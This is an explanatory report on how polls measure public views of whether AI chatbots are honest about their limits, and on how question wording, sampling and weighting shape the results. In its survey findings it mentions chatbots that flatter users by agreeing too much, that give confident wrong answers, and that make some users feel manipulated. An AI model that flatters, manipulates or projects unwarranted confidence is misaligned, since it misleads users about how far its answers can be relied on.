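# Polls on whether AI is honest about its limits, and how question wording shapes the answers

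## What these polls measure and how a survey answer is produced

Polls regularly ask people how much they trust what chatbots and similar artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell them. In November 2025, half of US adults reported "some" or "a lot" of trust in information from AI, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Less than five months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% thought they could trust such information most or almost all of the time.

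### Four qualities a question can ask about

Both polls asked about trust, meaning a user's readiness to rely on what a system produces. Trust is easy to confuse with accuracy, calibration and candour about limits. Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. If a system attaches "90% sure" to a batch of answers, about nine in ten of them should be right. Candour about limits is whether a system flags when it does not know the answer, is unsure of it or cannot do the task.

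Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. It attaches a warning to 45 answers, including 38 of the 40 errors. Its accuracy is only 60%, but its candour is high, and a user who heeds the warnings can rely on the other 55 answers, of which 53 are right. If the chatbot gives each flagged answer about an even chance of being right, it is still candid about its doubts but badly calibrated, because only 7 of the 45 are right. A rival that gets 75 answers right and never warns anyone is more accurate but has no candour. It is hard to guess which chatbot people would trust more, though the rival might well appeal more to someone settling a pub argument than to a nurse checking a dose.

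A poll that asks only about trust cannot distinguish between different reasons for trusting a chatbot. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as an abstract quality that researchers might measure by asking how confident someone is in another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Two respondents can therefore both report "some trust", one because the chatbot's answers usually turn out right and the other because it admits when it is guessing.

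Asking directly about accuracy or candour removes that ambiguity, but the answers are still beliefs. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) described "judgement or perceptual questions", which combine a fact with an evaluation, such as whether a neighbourhood has street noise. They thought such questions were a dubious way to establish facts, because perceptions and facts often correlate only weakly, but a perfectly good way to record perceptions. "Are AI answers accurate?" is a question of this kind. Measuring how candid a model is requires a test with known answers.

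### From question to answer

In the usual account, a respondent answers a question in four steps: understanding it, recalling whatever is relevant, making a judgement and selecting a response (Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, *Background Papers*). *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) applied these steps to attitudes, where people retrieve a mixture of beliefs and feelings. Wording can alter the result at every step, as this made-up question shows: "How often do AI chatbots tell people when they are unsure of an answer?"

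The respondent first has to decide what the words mean. One person takes "tell people" to mean a sentence in the reply itself, while another takes it to mean the small print under the text box. Pollsters tend to overestimate how much of a question respondents understand. Kalton and Schuman recount British research on television viewing in which almost everybody misread a question about the "proportion" of evening viewing time spent on news. Only one of the 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion. Respondents would presumably understand words such as "calibrated" or "hallucination" no better.

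Respondents next recall relevant experiences, and the question's wording affects which ones come to mind. "AI" may remind them of a news story about a lawyer's invented citations, while "the chatbot you use" is more likely to remind them of their own recent use. Memory is also biased on this subject, because users can remember a warning they saw on the screen but not a confident error they never caught. Errors are not easy to catch, either. In *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey by NORC and the Associated Press, only 20% of adults called it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

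The respondent must then combine these memories into a single judgement. Somebody who remembers two good recipes and one false medical claim must decide how much each counts. A phrase like "in general", which NORC used, encourages respondents to average over everything they remember, whereas mentioning health would lead them to give the false claim more weight.

Finally, respondents must fit their judgement to one of the options offered. A view such as "pretty good, but I'd check it" has no option of its own. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, note that people whose opinion lies near the border between two options are more likely to switch between them from one occasion to the next. Even yes-or-no questions can cause problems at this step. Donald Rugg reported in a 1941 article that 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy, while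 only 54% would "forbid" them (retold in Frankovic, *Forbid Or Allow?*). *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes this difference to the last step, where people with similar attitudes translate them differently into answers to the two questions.

Not everyone takes all four steps. Tourangeau and colleagues acknowledged that a respondent may choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question. Krosnick and Presser call settling for a good-enough answer "satisficing". In the mild form, people take each step with less care. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and look for a hint in the wording about which answer would be easy to defend. People are more likely to satisfice when the question is hard or when they have less ability or motivation to answer it. A question about chatbot candour is hard for someone who has never used a chatbot, and 38% of adults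 in NORC's November poll had never used AI in their personal lives. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds the four-step model productive but accepts that it neglected motivation and the social side of an interview, which research on satisficing and on conversation addresses.

### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

Poll results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac draws its sample by having interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. NORC also uses probability methods to recruit its standing panel, AmeriSpeak. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for small rewards, so nobody knows how likely any given adult was to end up in it. A readers' poll takes whoever visits a web page and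 chooses to answer. Collecting more answers gives a more precise picture of those people but doesn't make them representative of the population.

Some panels mix recruitment methods. Verasight, the polling firm behind *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low*, recruits partly from random addresses and random text messages, and partly through online targeting. Labels such as "representative" are of limited help to readers. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples, but the term had no consistent meaning across them.

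Every pollster then weights the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more and overrepresented groups count for less. This corrects for the characteristics in the weighting scheme and, at best, partly for others. Verasight weights on age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status, but not on AI use, which is closely tied to trust. In NORC's poll, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. If an online panel reached too few never-users, so that they were 28% of its sample instead of NORC's 38%, NORC's figures imply a trust result of about 55% instead of 50%. Weighting on education and age would correct some of that error, but probably not all of it.

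The margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample. For a simple random sample of n people and a percentage near 50, it is 1.96 times the square root of 0.25/n, and in 95 of 100 such samples the result would fall within that distance of the true figure. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults, the formula gives 2.6 points. Quinnipiac published 3.3 because it included the "design effect", the loss of precision that comes mainly from weighting. Its sample was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people. For a December 2025 poll of 1,146 adults, AP-NORC (2025) reported a margin of 4.0 points, where the simple formula gives 2.9. For the 224 independents and others in that poll, the margin was 9.1. Verasight's stated margin of 3.2 points for 1,000 people is almost exactly what the simple formula gives, so it makes little allowance for weighting. Verasight's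 panel is also partly opt-in, and a margin of error for such a panel assumes that it behaves like a random draw.

None of these margins of error accounts for question wording. A poll can have a margin of 3 points even if wording the question differently would have changed the headline result by 20 points.

### The split-sample experiment

The clean way to measure how much a question's wording affects the answers is to randomly split a survey's respondents into two groups and ask each group a different version. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says pollsters can do this simply by alternating the versions from one respondent to the next, flipping a coin, or using the last digit of the phone number. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics, experience of AI and every other trait, known or unknown. Any difference in their answers that is too large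 for chance must therefore come from the wording. Pollsters routinely split samples this way. For example, in a survey on facts and information, AP-NORC (2026) asked how often people get information about the government from various sources, and read the answer options in reverse order to half the sample.

How large is too large? Write p1 and p2 for the two groups' percentages, as proportions, and n1 and n2 for their sizes. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is

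sqrt( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

In a well-known experiment, a 1974 telephone survey, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a person who is against all churches and religion and wants to make a speech saying so. They asked one random group whether such a person should "be allowed to speak", and the other whether he should "be allowed the freedom to speak". The two versions call for the same decision. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that 65.8% of 503 people would permit the speech in the plain version and 71.7% of 487 in the version with "freedom".

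The first term of the formula is 0.658 × 0.342 / 503, or 0.000447. The second is 0.717 × 0.283 / 487, or 0.000417. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.000864, which is 0.0294, or 2.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 5.9 points is 2.0 times the standard error, just past the conventional threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the true effect runs from about 0.1 to 11.7 points, so the two words probably did move opinion, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

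Weighting would have widened the interval further. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests. If this survey had lost as much precision as Quinnipiac's did, the standard error would grow by about a quarter, to 3.7 points, and the interval would run from roughly −1 to 13, so the true effect could be zero. As a rule of thumb, a poll of 1,000 people that gives each wording to half the sample can detect an effect of 6 points or more when opinion is evenly divided, or about 8 or more after weighting. A null result from such a poll doesn't rule out smaller effects.

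Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment about forty years later on probability samples totalling 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "freedom" raised support for the speech by 2.8 points in the US and by between 3.5 and 8 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They found no significant effect in France, the United Kingdom or the four Nordic countries in the study. The effect appeared where people attached most importance to freedom as a value, which suggests that wording effects depend on what a word means to respondents. An effect found in one population or decade may not appear in another. Frankovic adds that double-digit gaps are the exception, and that several name-wording experiments at CBS had recently found no difference.

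Kalton and Schuman point out that a split sample tests whether two versions of a question agree, but usually cannot show which version is better. Still, across the 11 countries, the two versions of the speech question produced nearly the same ranking and spacing, with a correlation of 0.90. Schuman and Presser had proposed that changes in wording affect such comparisons less than they affect raw percentages. Kalton and Schuman judged this assumption often reasonable but not always true.

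Comparing figures from different pollsters gives much weaker evidence, because many things differ at once. Chance cannot explain the gap between 50% and 21%, since its standard error is under 2 points before weighting. Timing probably doesn't explain it either. Quinnipiac University (2025) had asked its question the previous April and got 22%, so opinion would have had to rise sharply by November and fall back by March. But the two polls also differed in their questions, answer options, recruitment methods and earlier questions. Quinnipiac's respondents had just told a live interviewer how excited and how concerned they were about AI. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and these two polls alone can't show how much each difference contributed to the 29-point gap. Isolating the effect of the questions would take a survey that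 put each one to a random half of the same sample and kept everything else the same.

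## Honest, accurate, confident or helpful: the quality people are asked to judge

NORC and Quinnipiac both asked about trust. Other pollsters ask whether AI is accurate, reliable, confident, fair, helpful or easy to understand. Pollsters hardly ever ask about candour. The quality they choose makes a big difference to the results. In one survey, the same people gave chatbots high marks for convenience more than twice as often as for accuracy.

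### Has anyone asked about candour directly?

No pollster appears to have asked the public directly, in a national probability survey, whether AI systems say so when they don't know something. The closest question put to a probability sample is in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which reports a January 2025 survey of 500 US adults who use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The centre asked whether the LLM each person used most ever seemed to "act in a confident way". 57% said yes, 29% no and 14% didn't know.

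This is a weak stand-in for candour. The other items covered humour, anger, sadness, hope and jealousy, so respondents probably took confidence to be a matter of manner. The Imagining the Digital Future Center seems to have taken it that way too, since *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) lists the result alongside sarcasm and a sense of humour. The word "ever" also sets a low bar, because users of both the imaginary chatbot that flagged nearly all its errors and the rival that never gave a warning could truthfully say that theirs sometimes acts in a confident way.

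Some surveys on opt-in panels come a little closer. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), YouGov interviewed 1,000 online panellists who use AI for emotional or social purposes, and 35% ticked "agree with you too much" in a list of things AI ever seems to do. Such flattery is a failure of honesty, but not necessarily of candour about limits, since a chatbot can side with a user in every quarrel and still warn that it is unsure about a drug dose. The questionnaire does use the word "honest", but only about the respondents themselves, who rated the statement "I am open and honest when I chat with AI".

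Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, put two relevant questions to 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly, drawn from YouGov's opt-in panel in May 2025. One question was how important it would be, on various topics, "to know when the AI chatbot is not confident in its response". 79% rated this important for health and medical advice, 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for role-play and games. People evidently want candour, but this question doesn't measure whether they think they get it. The other question was how far chatbots provide "sufficient information to help you evaluate the trustworthiness of a response". 41% chose "quite a bit" or "very much", the top two answers, and 43% chose "somewhat". Both warnings and links to sources count as such information, so a chatbot that cites many sources but never admits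 doubt could score well.

*Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) describes a readers' poll in which about 60% agreed that they had seen AI give a confident wrong answer.

Pollsters may have a good reason not to ask directly whether a chatbot is honest about its limits, because users see its warnings but seldom notice where one was missing. Suppose chatbots A and B each attach a warning to 20 of 100 answers. Those 20 are the only answers A had shaky grounds for, but B had shaky grounds for another 40 as well. A flags all its doubtful answers and B only a third, yet their users see the same number of warnings. A pollster could instead ask about something people can observe, such as whether a chatbot told them in the past month that it didn't know an answer. That would count admissions, but it wouldn't show how many there should have been.

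Most polls therefore ask about something else. In a 2024 AP-NORC and USAFacts poll, about two-thirds of US adults were not very or not at all confident that AI tools provide reliable and factual information, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding…* reports how often people notice hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Of Britons who use AI to find facts, 23% said they encounter them very or fairly often and 17% said they never had. A question about errors comes closer to measuring candour than a question about trust, but people may well count a false answer the same way whether or not it came with a warning.

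### Accurate, convenient and helpful

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, from Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, shows how much ratings of AI can depend on the quality people are asked to judge. Pew surveyed 5,111 US adults on its standing panel from 20 to 26 October 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Among people who got health information from AI chatbots, 48% called it extremely or very convenient to get, 41% extremely or very easy to understand, 23% highly personalised and 18% highly accurate.

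Both ratings come from the same group of people in the same week, so differences in sampling, timing and experience of AI can't explain the 30-point gap between convenience and accuracy. These are different qualities, so the gap also isn't a wording effect like the one in the "freedom to speak" experiment. A headline would be misleading if it presented either rating as a verdict on AI health information as a whole.

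Pew Research Center's *What do Americans want from their health information sources?* (2026) compares chatbots with other sources, and how well chatbots do depends heavily on which quality users are asked to judge. The table gives the percentage of each source's users who chose "extremely" or "very".

| Source of health information | Accurate | Easy to understand | Convenient to get |
|---|---|---|---|
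| Health care providers | 65% | 55% | 49% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 41% | 48% |
| Social media | 7% | 30% | 40% |

Chatbots score within a point of health care providers on convenience and within a point of major health websites on ease of understanding. On accuracy, they trail providers by 47 points and websites by 30. People rated only the sources they used, so each row describes a different group.

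Accuracy scored low mainly because 59% of chatbot users chose neither end of the scale, while 23% called the information not too or not at all accurate. Respondents' ratings of the four qualities also reflected more than a general liking for chatbots. Users under 50 were more likely than older users to find the information easy to understand (47% against 31%) and personalised (30% against 10%), but the age groups hardly differed on accuracy.

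These percentages describe a larger group than the 22% of adults who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, because they include people who do so rarely. The group's size can be estimated from the accuracy ratings. Among frequent users, 45% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used chatbots for health sometimes or rarely. For the overall figure to be 18%, frequent users must make up (18 − 13)/(45 − 13), or about 16%, of the group. They are 7% of all adults, so the group is about 45% of adults. The same calculation with the personalisation ratings gives 38%, and rounding makes both estimates rough. Around four in ten adults therefore rated chatbots, and nearly half of those rarely used them for health. If people who sometimes use chatbots for health rate their accuracy at least as highly as people who rarely do, leaving out the rare users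 would raise the 18% to 23% or more.

Candour was not among the four qualities. Pew did ask all adults about one kind of openness, and 73% said it was extremely or very important that the people who give them health information are transparent about conflicts of interest. But that question was about people, not AI, and it did not cover whether they admit gaps in their knowledge.

Eight months later, Pew asked about helpfulness. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of chatbot health users…*, 47% of people who use chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. Helpfulness is an easy standard to meet, since a reply can help someone by explaining the jargon in a lab report or suggesting questions for a doctor even if one of its details is wrong. A reassuring answer may also feel helpful until the user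 learns it is false. Admitting ignorance is often unhelpful in the moment, so a chatbot that does so might be rated lower.

The 29-point gap between "helpful" and "accurate" can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the surveys differed in other ways. Pew Research Center questioned a separate sample of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, and people may have been using better models by then. The percentages were also based on different groups. The June group included anyone who had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed health and medical reasons. Such a list probably reminds people of past uses, and so brings in some who wouldn't have said they get "health information" from a chatbot.

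### Believable, accurate and trustworthy

Warren and colleagues asked their 1,000 chatbot users to rate AI responses on qualities much closer in meaning than convenience and accuracy, using a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("very"). The responses averaged 3.41 for believable, 3.39 for accurate, 3.14 for trustworthy and 2.30 for biased.

The standard error of each average is between 0.03 and 0.04, before adjusting for weighting. The 0.02 difference between "believable" and "accurate" is within sampling error, but the 0.25 difference between "accurate" and "trustworthy" is too large to be chance. Users seem not to fully trust even answers they consider fairly accurate. That makes sense if they don't know which answers are wrong, though they may also have been thinking of privacy, bias or the companies.

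The tie between "believable" and "accurate" is more worrying, because a fluent falsehood can be believable. If people cannot check most answers, they may be rating accuracy by how believable the answers sound. Four in five of these users did report false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, although 27% said this happened only rarely. They could report only the errors they caught.

### What "confident" means

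Before the survey, in March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI daily or weekly. In hour-long sessions, they showed each person mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medication's side effects. One reply was marked as high confidence and another as low confidence, using a "high" or "low" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a phrase such as "I can't confirm this information".

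All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what that would tell them. Suppose a reply makes ten statements about a drug and carries the label "85% confident". The interviewees' interpretations lead to quite different conclusions:

- If confidence is the chance that the reply is right, there is a 15% risk that it is wrong.
- If confidence is the share of the reply that is right, one or two of the ten statements are wrong, and the user has no idea which.
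- If confidence is fidelity to a source, most of the reply follows the page it cites, but the page itself could be mistaken.
- If confidence means that the chatbot has already checked the answer, the user needn't bother.

One interviewee took the last view explicitly, saying that if the chatbot was very confident, it had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads 85% as "already verified" is likely to check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct". A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but their answers show that a pollster cannot assume everyone shares the same one.

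This affects even the most direct question about candour in their own survey. The 79% who considered it important to know when a chatbot is "not confident" about health advice may have wanted different things: a probability, a note that part of the answer was doubtful, or a note that nobody had checked it.

Other polls measure respondents' own confidence. The 2024 AP-NORC and USAFacts question was about people's confidence in AI tools, while KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked about people's confidence in themselves. Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) report in *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* that 56% of adults, and half of those who use AI, were not confident they could tell true from false in information from chatbots. Warren and colleagues asked users a similar question, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbot responses,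 and only 4.6% answered "not at all confident". The results are less contradictory than they look, because every other option on that five-point scale expressed at least some confidence. A headline about "low confidence in AI answers" could refer to the certainty an AI expresses, the public's confidence in AI or the public's confidence in its own judgement.

Pollsters can avoid much of this by describing what the chatbot does. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a poll by a company that sells security products, hints at how much difference plain wording can make. It asked 280 people who don't use chatbots which security features would matter to them. Of these, 37.5% chose "flagging when a response might be wrong or misleading", but only 11.4% chose "a confidence or reliability score for responses". The features differ, since a flag appears only when there is a problem while a score needs interpreting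 every time, but both tell users when a response may be unreliable.

### How a show of confidence changes the ratings

If people judge accuracy partly by how an answer sounds, a change in presentation should change their ratings even when the answer stays the same. Warren and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with 5,151 US chatbot users, also from YouGov's panel. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or started the patient on 500 mg instead of 100.

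The answer appeared on its own or with one of five additions: a confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so "high confidence" could appear under a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

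Before participants learned the truth, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On the five-point accuracy scale, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. The gap is 0.16 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. In a random pairing of someone who saw a right answer with someone who saw a wrong one, the person who saw the right answer would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

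Expressing confidence raised accuracy ratings just as much as being correct did. Among people who saw some expression of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The researchers found no sign that this increase depended on whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. But in a poll, a shift of 0.16 standard deviations would move a reported percentage near 50 by about six points, as much as the word "freedom" did in Schuman and Presser's experiment.

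Perceived accuracy could therefore rise just because chatbots sound more confident, even if their answers are no better. And if a chatbot becomes more candid, by expressing low confidence when it has reason to, its ratings might fall.

Asking people whether they have enough information to judge an answer is no better as a measure of candour. Warren and colleagues used a version of this question in the experiment, and scores were nearly the same whether the chatbot expressed high confidence (3.43) or low confidence (3.39), so the question did not distinguish an empty assurance from a warning.

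The format of the indicator had small effects. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, 0.13 standard deviations below plain labels and 0.16 below source icons. People's stated preferences are evidently a poor guide to how they respond when they see an indicator. Many of the indicators did no better than showing nothing.

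Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Correctness now produced a gap of 1.9 standard deviations, about twelve times the gap in accuracy ratings beforehand. Average trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Part of the extra fall may have occurred because people who saw high confidence started from more favourable ratings and had further to drop.

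The experiment probably overstates how often people reward candour in daily life, because nobody reveals the right answer after an ordinary chat. In other ways it may understate the effects, since participants looked at a single static screenshot and had nothing to lose by believing it. All of them were Americans who already used AI, and they knew the chatbots of mid-2025. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which runs its own chatbot, although the finding that most indicators made little difference is unlikely to help Meta promote it.

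A confident tone may also discourage people from checking a chatbot's answers. The security vendor F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK in April 2026 and announced that 35.5% of users rarely or never check chatbot responses that sound confident. But its chart gives the same figure for chatbot answers in general, so it is unclear whether respondents had confident-sounding answers in mind.

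### Can a machine be honest?

People who think that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions will have trouble with the question "Are AI chatbots honest?" On the usual account, lying means saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive, and an honest person could lie but doesn't. Asking whether chatbots are accurate doesn't raise this problem.

One woman in F-Secure's survey thought AI was probably less of a risk than people, who can be "deceitful on purpose". If a poll asked her whether chatbots are honest, she could reasonably say yes because they have no motive to lie. A 68-year-old man who told ABC News, "I just don't think AI produces truth", could reasonably say no because he was judging their output. The two might give opposite answers even if they agreed completely about how often chatbots are wrong.

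A respondent who thinks a machine cannot lie could defend either answer when asked whether AI is honest: "yes", because something that cannot lie never does, or "no", because honesty is a virtue and machines have none. Strictly speaking, both are wrong, just as they are when someone who has never smoked is asked whether they have stopped. The best answer is that the question doesn't apply, if the pollster offers that option. If not, it is sensible to work out what the pollster probably wants to know. Most people will take that to be whether they can believe what chatbots tell them, so they will treat "honest" as another word for "accurate" or "trustworthy", and again they won't be judging candour.

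Most respondents could probably say whether a chatbot is honest without a theory of machine minds. People already speak of an honest mirror or of statistics that lie, and nobody supposes that a mirror has intentions. In this looser sense, "honest" means roughly "not misleading". But a chatbot can mislead either by giving wrong answers or by failing to show when an answer is uncertain, and a respondent who says that chatbots are dishonest could mean either.

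Some evidence suggests that people find moral qualities harder to judge. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 9% of LLM users didn't know how satisfied they were with the models' accuracy, compared with 23% for fairness and 28% for "care in following human ethics". Some of these people may have doubted that ethics applies to software, and others may never have used an LLM for anything that raised an ethical question. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

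Other questions in the same survey avoid the problem. The centre asked whether an LLM "acts like it" makes moral judgments about right and wrong, and 43% said it does so at least a small amount of the time. People can answer by describing the LLM's behaviour, whatever they think is behind it. The centre also asked half the sample whether they had ever felt manipulated by an LLM, and 21% said yes, 70% said no and only 9% didn't know. Manipulation implies intent, as lying does, but respondents only had to report their own feelings.

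This approach suits candour about limits, because candour concerns what the reply contains. A pollster could ask, "When an AI chatbot can't find a reliable answer, does it usually tell you so, or does it usually give you an answer anyway?" Respondents wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot meant to deceive, but they would still be guessing about any doubts the chatbot didn't disclose, and some might take "reliable" to mean "from a reputable website". It would help to test the question first in cognitive interviews, which ask people what they had in mind when they answered. Eight such interviews revealed at least four meanings of "confident".

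## AI, chatbots or answers: what people picture when they reply

NORC asked people about information from AI, and Quinnipiac University asked about information generated by AI. Other pollsters ask about chatbots, large language models or the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. These terms cover different products, so anyone asked about "AI" has to decide which product, or mix of products, to judge.

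The choice matters especially in polls about candour, because a spam filter or a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't answer questions and so never has to admit that it doesn't know. Someone picturing such a machine when a pollster asks whether "AI" is open about its limits can only guess what the pollster means or give a general opinion of the technology.

### How much each noun covers

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact questions and overall results of a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Pew asked the same people about several of these terms, and the results differed widely. About half (51%) said they interact with "artificial intelligence (AI)" at least once a day, but only 24% said they use an AI chatbot that often. At least 27% must therefore have been counting other things, such as search results or film recommendations. Only 3% had heard nothing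 at all about AI, while 13% had heard nothing at all about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot".

In the same survey, 60% said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% said they ever use a chatbot. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries without using chatbots, and a pollster who asks only chatbot users about candour will miss them. One in ten were not sure whether they read the summaries, and in August 2025 Pew Research Center found that 13% were not sure how often they came across them. People who don't notice that AI wrote an answer can hardly judge whether it was candid.

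Many pollsters add brand names to help people recognise the product. Imagining the Digital Future (2025) asked whether people ever use large language models "such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot or an open source LLM", and 52% of US adults counted as users. A few weeks later, 34% told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT. The pollsters and samples differed, but a longer list of products is bound to cover more users. Brand names also tie the answers to particular brands. By February 2026, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, almost as many as used any chatbot, while 6% used Claude. National opinion of "chatbots" is therefore mostly opinion of ChatGPT, and a much more candid rival would barely affect the results.

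Changing the noun in a question doesn't always change the answers much. In the 2024 AP-NORC and USAFacts poll, 8% of Americans thought results from AI chatbots were always or often based on factual information, and 12% thought so of AI-assisted search engines, according to ABC News. That 4-point gap is small compared with the 30-point gap between "convenient" and "accurate" in Pew's health survey, although two ratings this low couldn't have differed by much.

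### The first thing that comes to mind

Pew also asked people to name, in a few words, the first type of AI they think of. This question came before those about chatbots, which might otherwise have suggested an answer. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and LLMs (6%). Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of a type. Search engines got 3% and virtual assistants 2%. Social media, medicine, scams and driverless cars were among the answers that each got 2% or less. Pew classified 16% of the answers as "other", and 8% of people gave no answer.

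About 40% of adults first thought of something that answers questions, counting chatbots, LLMs, search engines and virtual assistants. The rest would not necessarily picture a robot when a pollster asks about "information from AI", because "information" rules robots out. But they could still picture fake videos, or news articles that a publisher wrote with AI. Someone who distrusts "information generated by AI" because of fake videos is judging the people who make them, so the answer has little to do with whether a chatbot admits what it doesn't know.

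What people associate with AI also changes over time. Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, found that only about six in ten Americans considered chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational humanoid robots to be examples of AI. They suggested that people may reserve the term for technology that doesn't exist yet. Their figure can't be compared with Pew's 29%, because recognising an example on a list is a different task from thinking of one. If people increasingly take "AI" to mean chatbots, trust in "AI" could rise or fall without anyone changing their mind about any particular product.

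### Effects on oneself and effects on society

Two people who picture the same chatbot may still judge different things about it. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* uses this idea to explain why two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

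Second Raven, which surveys people with AI-assisted interviews, put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, but others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some were not thinking of anything they used.

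The effects people had considered mattered more than the product they had pictured. Most had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or misinformation. In this group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

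Chance can't explain the 31-point gap in agreement. The two groups contained roughly 320 and 180 people, so its standard error is about 4.4 points before weighting. But Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people were thinking about "determined entirely" how they answered, because nobody assigned respondents to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have mentioned jobs and surveillance because those are the obvious reasons to give, especially as the interviewer asked for their thoughts after they had answered. Another factor, such as following the news closely, may also have made people both more critical and more likely to mention society. The interviews do establish that people who gave the same answer had often considered different things, and that those considerations were associated with very different opinions.

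Pew's February 2026 survey provides a check, because Pew asked everyone about AI's impact over the next 20 years both on society and on "you, personally". For society, 16% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one. For themselves, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one. The same people answered both questions, so the shift can't come from one group being more optimistic than the other. It is in the direction expected from Second Raven's interviews, but at 7 to 9 points it is much smaller than the gaps of around 30 points between Second Raven's groups. Much of those gaps may therefore reflect who was in each group. A stronger test would be to ask a random half of the sample to consider only their own use of AI, and the other half to consider only its effects on the country.

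The explanation of the two polls is also incomplete. Second Raven described its overall result as familiar, but it found half as much disagreement as Ipsos did, and it never asked its respondents Pew's question. The original results don't strictly conflict either, since a person can find AI products useful on balance and still be more worried than excited about where the technology is heading.

### The same system under another name

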